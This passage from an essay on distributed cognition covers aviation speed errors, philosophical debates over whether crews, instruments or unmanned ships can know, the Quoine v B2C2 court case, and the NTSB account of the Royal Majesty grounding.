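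Training slides on NASA's website describe a procedure in which this could easily happen. The crew types the take-off weight into a tablet computer, which calculates the speeds. When the final load figures arrive, the crew enters the aircraft's weight without fuel into the flight management system, the aircraft's main navigation and performance computer, and then copies in the speeds from the tablet. Comparing the speeds on the two devices will catch a copying error but not a wrong weight on the tablet, because the wrong speeds will match. The flight management system also calculates rougher speeds of its own from the weight entered there. Like the third bearing in a ship's fix, these can reveal the error, provided that someone compares them with the tablet's speeds and asks why they differ. In one case in the slides, an error in entering the weight led to an aircraft's tail striking the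 runway.

Such mistakes appear regularly in safety reports. According to *FMS Data Input Errors*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the airlines' trade association found 309 reports of data-entry errors in flight management systems between 2007 and 2011. About a fifth of these involved performance data. The figures don't include the number of flights or unreported errors, so they don't give a rate. The worst take-off accident of this type destroyed a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax in 2004 and killed its whole crew.

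This work corrects the emphasis of Hutchins's paper more than its description. Hutchins showed that crews have many chances to compare speeds, while the thesis focuses on whether what they compare comes from separate sources. The thesis also treats the automation as a third agent alongside the pilots, whereas the most important objects in Hutchins's example are a printed card and plastic markers, which do nothing until someone moves them.

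### Habits from another cockpit

In *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) object that both Hutchins and the later work on take-off speeds leave out how pilots move. They collected recordings of pilots thinking aloud and of the debriefings after pilots' regular simulator assessments. They also showed pilots recordings of their own simulator flights and asked them to recall what they had been doing.

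They conclude that much of flying consists of practised sequences of movement, which they call flows or "kinetic melodies". Each action leads to the next without the pilot having to work it out. These sequences are hard to notice in a pilot who always flies the same aircraft, because they fit the cockpit, but they become visible when airlines ask pilots to fly more than one type. The second cockpit is laid out differently, but something in it sets off the sequence learned in the first. The pilot may then miss a speed, or an action that depends on one, even though he knows what it should be.

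Hutchins says that a pilot names the regions of the dial by applying a schema, a learned pattern for seeing it. Roth and colleagues reply that if schemas were enough, Tiger Woods and a hobby golfer with the same schema would swing a club the same way. Their point fits Hutchins's later view that he had neglected the navigators' bodies. It also means that a cockpit needs more than the card, the markers and a competent pilot to remember a speed. The system can still forget if the pilot's hands follow the order of actions used in another aircraft.

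Their evidence comes largely from simulator sessions and from pilots explaining their own actions afterwards. People are often poor at explaining what they do automatically, though the recordings gave these pilots specific actions to explain. The comparison between aircraft types is more persuasive, because it shows pilots following a habit in an aircraft where it doesn't apply.

### What normal flights can show about smaller crews

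Watching ordinary flights is the best way to find out what the second pilot does beyond his official tasks. For example, airlines have a rule that one pilot calls for the flaps and the other moves the handle. Hutchins thinks they probably adopted it so that the pilot flying could keep his hands on the controls, because moving the flaps tends to pitch the nose up or down. The rule also means that a second person sees the speed before the wing changes. An engineer who gave the flying pilot a flap switch on the control column would solve the original problem but unknowingly remove this check.

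Observers also find practices that would be hard to guess from a list of the equipment's functions. Hollan and colleagues report that pilots routinely put the weather radar's test pattern on the screen to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is in progress.

Judging from Hutchins's account, a pilot flying alone would still have the booklet and the markers, which Hutchins says help a solo pilot by reducing the time he spends looking at the dial. He would lose the second dial set by another person, the read-back, and the spoken speeds that let him keep his eyes on other things. A computer could speak the speeds and compare them with the wing setting, but if it used the same wrong weight as the pilot, it would repeat his mistake.

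Observation is much worse at showing how much these losses matter. Hutchins saw no crew fail to set its speeds in over 100 flights. But if crews failed on 1 flight in 100, which would be an appalling rate for an airline, someone who watched 100 independent flights would still have about a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. The number of checks also does not measure how often the second pilot catches something the first has missed. Extra people do not guarantee a check, as in the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214, when three pilots in the cockpit realised too late how slow they were.

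The Boeing 727 carried a flight engineer, a position that modern airliners no longer have. Hollan and colleagues describe an episode in which a 727 engineer explained a fuel leak to the two pilots by talking and gesturing at his panel, and flicked a gauge with his finger to see whether the needle would move. The recording shows what the engineer contributed, but it can't show whether two pilots with automatic fuel monitoring would have found the leak sooner or later than he did. Hollan and colleagues accept that observations sometimes leave several explanations open, and recommend experiments designed to resemble the real work. For proposals to fly airliners with one pilot, that means testing a pilot alone in a simulator on tasks where mistakes are possible. If Roth and colleagues are right about flows, the first pilots tested will also bring habits they learned while flying with a second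 pilot.

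## Arguments over whether the system itself knows and whether the theory needs people

Hutchins's field studies show how information moves through a crew and how a crew copes when an instrument fails. They can't settle whether the crew as a whole knows anything, because two observers could agree about every number and spoken word and still disagree about that. Philosophers have argued over this question since the early 2000s, often using telescopes and laboratories as examples. They also disagree about whether distributed cognition is a theory of people who use tools or of any system that handles information.

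A hypothetical ship enters the same harbour three times. The first time, five people find its position by hand from landmarks on the shore. The second time, a satellite receiver and a computer find the position while one officer watches the screen. The third time, nobody is aboard and the computer also steers. The position on the chart or screen is correct each time. Does anyone, or anything, know where the ship is in each case?

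### Hutchins's literal claim

Hutchins would say that the crew of five, together with its instruments, knows how to bring the ship in. According to Blomberg, Hutchins holds that a navigation team as a whole perceives, remembers, detects errors and reflects on itself, and can even show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of Hutchins's colleagues asked whether he felt safe applying such words to anything outside the head. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, quotes his answer: "It's not a metaphorical extension at all."

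Part of his case rests on organisation. The same five people will perform a task differently under a strict chain of command than they will as equals, even though each of them knows the same things in both cases. The skill of bringing a ship into port therefore depends on how the people and instruments are organised, and no single member has all of it.

This is a good reason to say that the crew has a skill, but a weaker reason to say that it knows facts. Eleven good footballers can make a bad team, and people say that a team knows how to defend without supposing that it has beliefs. Vaesen mentions a modest reading of Hutchins that almost nobody would dispute. On this reading, knowing something just means holding correct information, so even the computer on the empty ship knows the ship's position. Hutchins's critics are mostly talking about endorsed knowledge, which somebody has to vouch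 for.

### Giere and the space telescope

Ronald Giere accepts that a system of people and instruments can be cognitive, but denies that it can know. His main example is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its detectors turn faint light into electronic signals, computers process the signals, satellites relay them to earth, and more computers turn them into images for astronomers to interpret. No group of people could produce these images without the equipment. Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, describes the whole system as a hybrid of physical mechanisms, computers and a human culture. He sees no need for a concept of distributed knowledge beyond what people know collectively in the ordinary sense. Giere (2006) adds that people are the only sources of agency in such a system.

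Giere decides whether a system is cognitive by looking at its product. Just as a farm is an agricultural system because it yields agricultural products, a system is cognitive because it yields the kind of thing that human thinking yields, such as a belief or a representation. This makes "cognitive" a very broad technical term. Toon (2014) notes in *Friends at last?* that Giere even counted distant galaxies as part of a cognitive system when their gravity bends light towards Hubble and magnifies what lies behind them.

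"Know", by contrast, keeps its everyday meaning for Giere. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers far faster than they could alone, so the pair performs a cognitive task. But only the person can remember the answer or regret forgetting it, and it would be odd to say that the pair does.

Vaesen argues that Giere can't have it both ways. He divides the production of scientific knowledge with Hubble into four steps:

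capture of light → transmission to earth → formatting for human readers → conversion of data into knowledge

When engineers or biologists explain a system by dividing it like this, each part does something different from what the whole does. No single part of a watch keeps time, for instance. But if only a person can know, then the scientist performs the last step, and the last step is producing knowledge, which was supposed to be the job of the whole system. Vaesen concludes that there are really two systems:

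(capture → transmission → formatting) → (conversion)

Giere wanted to replace the traditional picture, in which instruments supply data and scientists do the thinking that turns it into knowledge. In that picture, even if the equipment did all the calculations and wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until a scientist approved the report.

One could reply that producing knowledge is different from having it, so the equipment might help produce knowledge that only people have. Vaesen answers that correct data become knowledge when a person interprets and justifies them, so the person produces the knowledge as well as having it. He also denies that the telescope is part of the astronomer's thinking just because the astronomer depends on it. We depend on the sun to see by day, but nobody studies it as part of the human mind.

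The weakest step in this argument is the inference that, because only one part makes the final conversion, the other parts belong to a different system. In a bakery only the oven turns dough into bread, but we don't usually conclude that the mixing belongs to a separate system. Vaesen could answer that he needs much less, since he says we should keep the more traditional two-system description if it explains as much as Giere's. His argument is therefore better at showing that Giere doesn't need distributed cognition to explain scientific knowledge than at showing that Giere contradicts himself.

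Vaesen also relied on the parity principle, roughly the idea that people and machines that do equivalent work deserve the same description. On this principle, a whole system that can think should also be able to know. Giere replied that Vaesen had misinterpreted the principle, and that he himself rejected it anyway. In his view, scientific thinking is centred on humans but extends beyond their bodies. This answers the charge of inconsistency, since Giere never committed himself to treating people and machines alike. But his view still puts a person at the centre with instruments around them, which is fairly close to the picture Vaesen describes.

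The four steps fit a telescope better than a ship. On the ship with five people, sailors capture the data themselves, and the plotter chooses which landmarks they sight next. Because his judgement affects the start of the process as well as the end, it is hard to say where data stop and knowledge begins. On the ship with one officer, information moves in one direction, from the receiver to the screen to the officer, so the two are easy to separate. Automation can therefore make Vaesen's analysis fit a system that it fitted poorly before.

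### Doubts about groups as agents

Giere and Vaesen both discuss knowledge as something individuals have, and the philosopher Robert Rupert gives a reason for limiting it to them. According to Blomberg, Rupert accepts that a navigation team may be a computational system "of a sort", but sees no explanatory benefit in calling it cognitive. He thinks that thinking happens inside people, though it depends heavily on their tools and surroundings. For a group to count as a thinker, the representations it uses would have to be mental. A number in a bearing log is a conventional sign that prompts a thought in whoever reads it, and Rupert argues that several well-known theories of mental representation don't count such signs as mental.

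Blomberg doubts that Hutchins can draw the boundary of the system in the right place. Hutchins puts boundaries where the flow of information drops off steeply, but the telephone line between the men sighting landmarks and the men at the chart carries only a few digits at a time. By Hutchins's own criterion, the team might therefore be two or more smaller systems. Blomberg thinks the case for treating the whole team as a thinker also needs the claim that the team is an agent, which many people find hard to accept. Critics say they can explain whatever the team does by what its members do and say to one another.

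Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group is an agent when its work depends on representations that no member has in mind. In a post office queue, for example, the clerk relies on an order of arrival that none of the customers could recite. Blomberg doesn't claim to have shown that such groups are agents, and a queue would be a very limited one.

His suggestion gives an odd result for the empty ship, where every number in the computer's memory meets the condition because nobody is aboard to have it in mind. The condition picks out something interesting only when the system has members who could have the representation in mind but don't.

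### Palermos's case for groups that know

Palermos (2015), in *Active Externalism, Virtue Reliabilism and Scientific Knowledge*, argues that groups can know things in the full sense. He starts from virtue reliabilism, a theory of individual knowledge. It holds that to know something, a person must have a true belief that comes from a reliable process, the process must be properly integrated with the person's other abilities, and the person must deserve significant credit for being right. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment therefore doesn't know the time, because their belief is true by luck and they deserve no credit for it.

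This theory doesn't require the process to take place inside one head. Palermos argues that when several people and instruments continuously affect one another, nobody can separate the result into individual contributions, so the process belongs to all of them together. His example is the ATLAS team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which helped discover the Higgs boson. No member could have established alone that the particle exists. The credit belongs to the whole team, so he concludes that the knowledge does too. Someone who reads about the discovery in a magazine also knows that the particle exists, but by trusting a chain of reports that starts with the team.

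Giere objected that agency goes together with intention, responsibility and consciousness, which a laboratory doesn't have. Palermos replies that only some parts of a person's mind have these properties, and that we credit infants and animals with minds even though they lack some properties of adult minds. He thinks that to be responsible for a belief, a subject needs only to be able to notice and respond when something is wrong with the process behind it. Team members who keep affecting one another's work can do this together.

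That requirement closely resembles two of the tests for what a system still knows, error detection and recovery. For Palermos, whether a crew knows its position therefore depends partly on something an observer could check. A team that could no longer notice its own faults would no longer count as knowing, even if its output stayed correct for years.

The ship with one officer is a difficult case for him. If she selects which sensors the computer should trust, checks its position against the view from the window and corrects it, she and the equipment affect each other and might count as one extended knower. If she only reads the screen, information passes from the equipment to her but not back. She may still know the position, but by relying on a trustworthy source, as the magazine reader does with the Higgs boson.

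Palermos gives no credit to instruments. When someone uses a telescope, any credit the user doesn't deserve goes to the people who developed it. On that basis the empty ship knows nothing, though its builders deserve praise for its accuracy. In a footnote, he writes that only a research team can establish certain facts scientifically, unless technology could somehow emulate the team's whole process. He doesn't say whether the emulation would then be a knower or would only remove the need for one.

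Palermos's account also implies that technicians who keep an experiment running and interact with the scientists throughout belong to the group that knows, even if they don't understand the result. Some scientists would dislike this, but Palermos accepts it and points out that no single scientist can defend the whole result either. By the same reasoning, a sailor who reads out three digits without thinking of them as a direction is part of the group that knows where the ship is.

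Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, asks whether such cases need a group knower. A person may simply know something with other people's help, or other people's thinking may be part of the process by which that person comes to know it. We have to say that the group itself knows something only if neither description works. Pritchard doesn't rule out group knowledge, but he thinks its defenders have to show why the weaker descriptions fail.

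Attributing knowledge only to individuals seems to work well on a ship. The plotter understands how bearings produce a position, can judge the triangle they form on the chart, and knows where the ship is because the others helped him. It works less well for the ATLAS experiment, where nobody can vouch for every part of the result. The argument for group knowledge is therefore strongest where no member understands enough to know the result alone, which makes ATLAS a better example than a bridge with a competent plotter.

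### Whether the theory needs anyone

Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, states the most permissive view, that distributed cognition focuses on a system of people and technology that "usually (but not necessarily) includes individuals". Halverson, a former student of Hutchins, was contrasting his approach with activity theory, a tradition of Russian and European origin that puts the individual at the centre. She doesn't describe a system without people or argue that the theory would explain one well.

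The theory already covers crews of different sizes, from the solo watch at sea to the full team in harbour. Going from one person to none is a bigger change, because no one is left to interpret a number or decide that it looks wrong.

Bonnie Nardi objected in 1996 to treating people and tools as equivalent parts. In her view a tool carries knowledge for the person who uses it, but can't know anything itself. People also act on what they know for reasons of their own, in ways nobody programmed. Halverson replies that using the same terms for people and artefacts doesn't equate them or deny anyone's humanity. She is right that using the same terms doesn't commit anyone to either, since a doctor can describe a heart and a mechanical pump in the same way without confusing them.

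But using the same terms for people and machines can still lead analysts to leave things out. Navy ships had phone talkers, crew members who received messages by telephone and passed them on when the recipient had a pause in his work. Hutchins describes them as information buffers, a term from computing for a place that holds data until the next part of a system is ready. Toon points out that, on this analysis, a silicon circuit could replace the phone talker so long as it performed the same computation. A simple circuit could store a message and send it on, but to match the phone talker it would also have to judge when a busy man at the chart table could take another number. The circuit also would not be learning the work, as a young sailor might.

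### Whose task is it?

Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, argues that we can describe a system as distributed cognition only if we treat it as performing a task. He separates the task from the process that carries it out. His example is multiplying 372 by 821, which he can't do in his head. On paper he multiplies 372 by 8, by 2 and by 1, writes each result in the right column, and adds them up:

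297,600 + 7,440 + 372 = 305,412

Magnus counts an activity as distributed cognition if the task would count as cognition when carried out by one mind alone, and the process is not contained within a single organism. For example, the task might be multiplication, and the process might involve nine one-digit multiplications, some carrying and adding, a pencil and a sheet of paper.

We also can't say what counts as a mistake without knowing the task. If someone is writing digits on a page, an onlooker can't call any of them wrong without knowing whether the writer is multiplying or making a pattern. Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, therefore say that a system counts as distributed cognition only "for task T".

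Magnus and McClamrock would probably say that an empty ship can have a task even though nobody aboard has it. They compare cognitive systems with feathers, which help a bird fly and keep it warm, although the bird never assigned them either job. Hutchins and Hollan have similarly suggested that goals can belong to institutions and need not belong to individuals. A shipping company can therefore give an empty ship its task, much as the Navy gives one to a crew.

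The company still has to choose a description of the task, and a different choice can reverse the verdict. The empty ship may find its position better than five people could, but it fails if the task also includes training the people who will find the position in future, as it did for the Navy teams. Magnus admits that choosing the right description is sometimes tricky, and that different descriptions can lead to different judgements of how well a system is doing. People at work can also notice that the task has changed. A crew that sees another vessel in distress can decide that arriving on time no longer matters, but on the empty ship somebody ashore has to notice the vessel, or somebody must have foreseen the situation.

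Magnus's two conditions leave unclear whether the empty ship qualifies. Finding a position would be cognition if one person did it mentally, and a computer's process is not contained within an organism. If the conditions are taken literally, the ship meets them, and so does any unattended computer that adds up a company's accounts overnight. But Magnus and McClamrock also write about mechanisms that underlie "someone's ability" to do a cognitive task and lie partly outside that person's body, which assumes that there is a person. They were writing about science, and probably had no reason to settle whether a system without people qualifies.

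### The computer as a social system without people

Hutchins's own reason for thinking that mental words literally apply to groups comes from the history of the computer. When Alan Turing described an abstract computing machine in 1936, he started from a person doing sums on paper, who looks at marks, follows rules and writes new marks, much as Magnus does with 372 and 821. The calculation is spread across the person and the paper. Turing kept the marks and the rules but left out the person.

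Cognitive scientists later used the computer as a model of what happens inside the head. Hutchins thinks this was a mistake, and that the computer is a better model of "a sociocultural system from which the human actor has been removed" (quoted in Halverson). In a passage quoted by Vaesen, he says that "The computer was made in the image of the sociocultural system", and that people then remade the human in the image of the computer. On his account, computational terms had therefore always fitted groups of people working with symbols.

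Hutchins later called this a category error because cognitive scientists had mistaken what a person does together with a social and material world for what goes on inside the person. In Bazerman's (1996) summary, they had modelled the formal tools that human thinking created and adapted to rather than the thinking itself.

On this argument, computational language naturally describes the empty ship, because it was meant for systems without people from the start. The argument also implies that the description leaves something out. Hutchins complained that the computer was a poor model of a person because it lacked the seeing, handling and acting that connect a person with the symbols. So we can't infer from a good computational description of a crew that a computer could do everything the crew did, because the description might already omit whatever the computer lacks.

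In May 2024 Hutchins spent a month at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study on a project that seems at first to reverse this view. According to Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence* (2024), he planned to study what happens outside a person, what happens inside, and how the two interact, all at the same time. He would model what happens inside on the architecture of generative AI, programs that produce text or images after training on many examples, and would emphasise how culture organises human experience.

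Hutchins now proposed to model people on a computer program, although he had earlier objected to modelling them on computers. But in 1995 he was objecting to models made of symbols and explicit rules, whereas generative AI relies on neural networks, and he was already using simple ones in his simulations then. The programs also learn from things people have written and made, which may suit his emphasis on culture, though the announcement doesn't give this as a reason.

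The project uses AI to model a person's internal processing and does not claim that AI could take a person's place in a crew. It is only a plan so far. But if it succeeded, researchers could describe an officer's thinking and the program that replaced her in similar terms. They would then have to look elsewhere for the remaining differences, perhaps in her body, her past or her responsibility for the ship. Experiments would be needed to show how groups of AI agents perform without people.

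### One ship with three crews

None of these writers discusses the imaginary ship, so the verdicts below are inferences from their general positions. Most concern who knows the ship's position, and the last two concern whether distributed cognition still applies.

| | Five people | One officer monitoring | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutchins | The crew with its instruments | The officer with her instruments | His terms allow "the system" |
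| Giere | The plotter and perhaps one or two others | The officer, if she knows the equipment is reliable | No one |
| Vaesen, using Giere's sense of "know" | The same people, with instruments supplying data | The officer, with equipment supplying data | No one, there are only data |
| Rupert | Individual members | The officer | No one |
| Blomberg | Undecided about the team | Undecided | His suggestion gives no useful answer |
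| Palermos | The team, if it can notice and correct faults | The officer, perhaps jointly with the equipment | No one, unless technology can emulate a whole team |
| Nardi | People | The officer | No one |
| Magnus | Applies, given a task | Applies, given a task | Unclear |
| Halverson | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Most of the disagreement about who knows the ship's position concerns the crew of five. Giere, Rupert and Nardi would say that individuals know it, while Hutchins and Palermos would say that the crew does. When only one officer is left, nearly all of them would say that she knows it, either alone or together with her equipment.

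That agreement depends heavily on what the officer understands. According to Vaesen, Giere thinks that scientific knowledge requires knowing that the results are reliably produced, or knowing what the whole system can do. An officer who has plotted positions by hand and knows how satellite receivers fail could meet that standard. An officer who has only read the screen might not, and then nobody aboard would possess endorsed knowledge of the position, even with an officer on the bridge.

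### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

Courts usually have to decide questions that philosophers can leave open. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered in a dispute over trades that computer programs had made with no person involved at the time.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a firm whose program traded on it. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside price information, and most of the usual offers disappeared. Some customers' collateral then appeared too small, so Quoine's software automatically closed their positions, buying ether at the best price available. The only offers left came from B2C2's program, at 10 bitcoin per ether, when the normal price was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,090 bitcoin for about 309 ether, instead of about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed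 the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake. Under the relevant rule, it mattered whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened. The majority of the court reasoned that the programs were deterministic, meaning that they could do only what they were programmed to do. It therefore considered what the person who wrote B2C2's program knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts were made. The test was whether he had known that anyone who accepted such a price would have to be mistaken, and whether he had meant to profit from that mistake.

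The majority found that he had not. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for times when the program had too little market information. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he thought it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

No judge held that the programs knew anything. The majority's approach resembles Giere's because it traces knowledge back to a person, but that person had done his work well before the event and wasn't watching when it happened. Mance imagines an observer who would notice a price 250 times too high, as a human trader at either firm very probably would have. Both companies' programs followed their instructions, but the error lasted until people looked at it.

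The majority's reasoning also depends on the programs being deterministic. If a program had learned its strategy from data, its maker might be unable to predict what it would offer or why, so a court could learn much less about the trade from what he knew when he built it.

### Facts, and the word "know"

More observation would not settle some of these disagreements. Hutchins and Giere could watch the same crew on a ship's bridge, agree about every bearing and correction, and still disagree about whether the crew knows the ship's position, because they use "know" differently. It is enough for each to say what he means by the word. The same is true of whether a telescope is "cognitive", since Giere made that a technical term and Rupert did not.

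Other disagreements are about facts. If Hutchins is right about organisation, the same people should perform differently when they are rearranged, which researchers can test. An observer can see whether an officer affects the computer's results or only reads them. An observer can also see whether she notices a false position, which on Palermos's view does much to determine who knows. Vaesen doubts that ideas developed for steering ships and taking orders in bars apply to abstract science. He would keep explaining scientific knowledge through individuals until someone shows that distributed cognition explains it better.

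The Singapore court needed a rule for deciding who should bear a loss, and a rule can do that well without being the right account of what knowledge is. A shipping company that asks whether its computer "knows" the ship's position may likewise want to find out who is to blame if the ship runs aground.

Whether a machine could have endorsed knowledge depends partly on facts and partly on what "endorsing" means. If it means being able to check a claim, give reasons for it and withdraw it when it proves wrong, people can test whether the empty ship's computer can do these things. If it requires conscious understanding, neither a perfect safety record nor any accepted test would settle the matter.

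## Accident reports on crews who had become monitors

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* resembled the imaginary ship on which a satellite receiver finds the position and one officer watches the screen. In June 1995 it ran aground while the screen showed it safely on course. Investigators reconstructed the voyage from logs and testimony. They later did the same for two airliners whose pilots were relying on automatic equipment: Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009, and Asiana flight 214, which hit a seawall in San Francisco in 2013. Hutchins never saw an airline crew fail to set its speeds. Accident reports provide evidence of failure that his flights could not, but they cover only crews for whom things ended badly.

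### A lost signal off Bermuda

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda at about noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard, bound for Boston, 677 nautical miles away. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes the voyage almost minute by minute.

Three officers took turns on the bridge in four-hour watches. An autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS satellite receiver to correct for wind and current. A separate Loran-C receiver calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. Soon after departure the navigator compared the two positions and found them within about a mile of each other.

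At 12:52 the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal because a cable had come loose from the antenna on the roof of the bridge. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position and the distance and direction travelled since. The ship's compass supplied the direction and its speed log the speed, but the receiver did not allow for wind or current pushing the ship off its track.

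The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the letters SOL and DR, meaning it had no satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. The officers understood these letters, but all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage.

The autopilot had a louder alarm for bad positions. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. This time it was comparing two estimates of the same kind:

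receiver's position = last satellite position + movement shown by compass and speed log

autopilot's estimate = receiver's earlier position + movement shown by the same compass and speed log

The difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted, because both had the same error, the speed of the drift multiplied by the time. The ship was 17 miles off its track after about 33 hours, so it had drifted at an average of about half a knot, or a quarter of a metre per second.

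### From the receiver to the chart

The correct information that the position was only an estimate existed on the bridge the whole time. It dropped out as the position passed from one node to the next:

| Where the position was | Form it took | Sign that it was only an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | Latitude and longitude | SOL and DR in small letters |
| Signal to the autopilot | The same numbers, labelled as GPS data | A code marking them as invalid |
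| Autopilot | Distance from the programmed track | None, because its software ignored the code |
| Radar screen | A map with the ship on its track | None |
| Paper chart | A mark every hour | None, because the officers copied only the numbers |

The receiver and the autopilot came from different manufacturers. The receiver's designers expected other equipment to read its code for invalid data, but the autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting. So the autopilot's software ignored the code, and people missed the warning at another step.

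The master, or captain, of the *Royal Majesty* required his officers to plot the ship's position every hour. This resembled the fix cycle on Hutchins's Navy ship, where each bearing came from a separate sighting, so a wrong one could enlarge the fix triangle. On the *Royal Majesty*, however, every mark came from the GPS receiver. Comparing the chart with the radar map could reveal a copying error, but not an error in the receiver.

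Loran-C could have exposed the error because it was independent of GPS. The second officer treated it as a backup for when GPS failed and said he did not use it to check GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile south-east of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off by 17:00, and Loran-C gave the right position after the grounding. The NTSB found no sign that Loran-C had malfunctioned and concluded that nobody had deliberately compared the two.

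### The wrong buoy

On the evening of 10 June the chief officer expected to pass the BA buoy, at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At about 18:45 a target appeared on the radar where he expected BA to be, and the ship passed it at 19:20. He could not identify the buoy by eye because the setting sun was glaring off the water. It was probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west-south-west of BA.

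This was a coincidence. The wind was pushing the ship west-south-west, and at half a knot it would have been about 15 miles off by then, so its position error nearly matched the distance and direction between the two buoys. An hour or two earlier or later, the same buoy would have appeared in the wrong place on the radar map.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lanes. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. A fishing boat radioed a warning that gave the cruise ship's position but not its name. The second buoy never appeared, but when the master telephoned to ask about it, the second officer said he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had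 missed the buoy.

The officer repeated the GPS position to the master as a sighting, and the master took it for an observation independent of the equipment. The master visited the bridge twice that evening, looked at the chart and the radar map, and left satisfied.

The depth alarm should have caught the error too. The officers normally set it to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbour. With the usual setting, the alarm might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. A lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and at 22:25 the ship ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

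### What the ship could still do

For the first several hours the output was good enough for the open ocean, because a drift of half a knot puts a ship only about 2 miles off after four hours. But error detection failed for about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

The crew came much closer to recovering than this suggests. When the ship swerved at about 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a longer range, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn to the right. The ship hit the shoal before the helmsman could respond. It took the master only a few minutes to discover that the ship was in the wrong place, using equipment that had been available all day, but he had no reason to look until it was too late.

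Training for new officers was also weak. The ship's owner had not bought the classroom and simulator training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The second officer learned on board over three weeks, mostly while everything was working, and no one tested what he had learned. He had been standing watches alone for only about three weeks when the ship ran aground. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the owner called for formal training, because an officer trained on board would have had very little experience of malfunctions. On the Navy ships Hutchins studied, novices also learned on the job, but they could see how other people's errors arose. A new officer on the *Royal Majesty* could learn from his colleagues how to operate the equipment and also pick up their misunderstanding of its alarm.

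Two lookouts were on duty in the last hours, and both saw lights that did not belong in the shipping lanes, so another person on the bridge would not necessarily have helped. A program that compared GPS with Loran-C could probably have raised the alarm hours earlier, and the NTSB recommended building in such a comparison. The autopilot's manual had already warned that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and it proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

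### Why it made sense to the crew

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage from the crew's point of view. They start from the principle that people act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited resources, so they ask why the officers' actions made sense at the time. They think listing what the officers should have done explains very little.

Their most useful distinction is between information that is available and information that people can observe. The DR and SOL letters were available for the whole voyage, but they were about one-sixth the size of the position numbers, on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. Officers went there to get a position to plot, and the screen showed one. Apart from the letters, the display looked the same in both modes, because the size and style of the numbers didn't change.

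Lützhöft and Dekker also show how an earlier repair made the failure harder to notice. The GPS signal used to drop out for a few minutes at a time, which made the radar map jump around and usually set off the position alarm. The crew learned to switch the autopilot to another mode until the signal returned. In February the company moved the antenna, which largely fixed the problem. By then the officers had learned that bad GPS data made the map jump, so when the loose cable produced a map that was steady but wrong, it seemed correct to them.

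Some of their other explanations are weaker. They suggest that the crew missed the chirp because leaving port is busy and dropping off the harbour pilot is risky, but the pilot left at about 12:30, more than 20 minutes before the first loss of signal. They also say that comparing two sets of coordinates by eye takes real mental work. That is true of a small difference, but at this latitude moving 15 miles west changes the longitude by about 20 minutes, or a third of a degree. Loran-C and GPS might have read 69°25′ and 69°05′, for example. An experienced officer who looked at both would probably have noticed the difference, but the officers didn't look because of their habits.

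Lützhöft and Dekker accuse the NTSB of citing research on how automation affects people and then blaming the crew for not trying harder. The accusation is only partly fair, because although the NTSB severely criticises the officers, its probable cause statement also names the owner's training and the equipment's design. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the NTSB concentrated on automation and virtually ignored basic seamanship.

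The dispute matters most for the second officer's claim to have seen the buoy. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that to him, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. This explains why he was not worried, but it doesn't excuse telling the master something false. A crew can't check its equipment against the outside world if its members report seeing things they haven't seen.

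### Asiana 214: nobody controlling the speed

When Asiana flight 214 approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013, the runway's glidepath signal, which guides aircraft down at the right angle, was out of service. The pilot flying, Lee Kang Kuk, therefore had to judge the descent largely by eye. He was still learning to fly the Boeing 777, with an instructor in the other seat. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*, he told investigators that he had been worried about making a visual approach.

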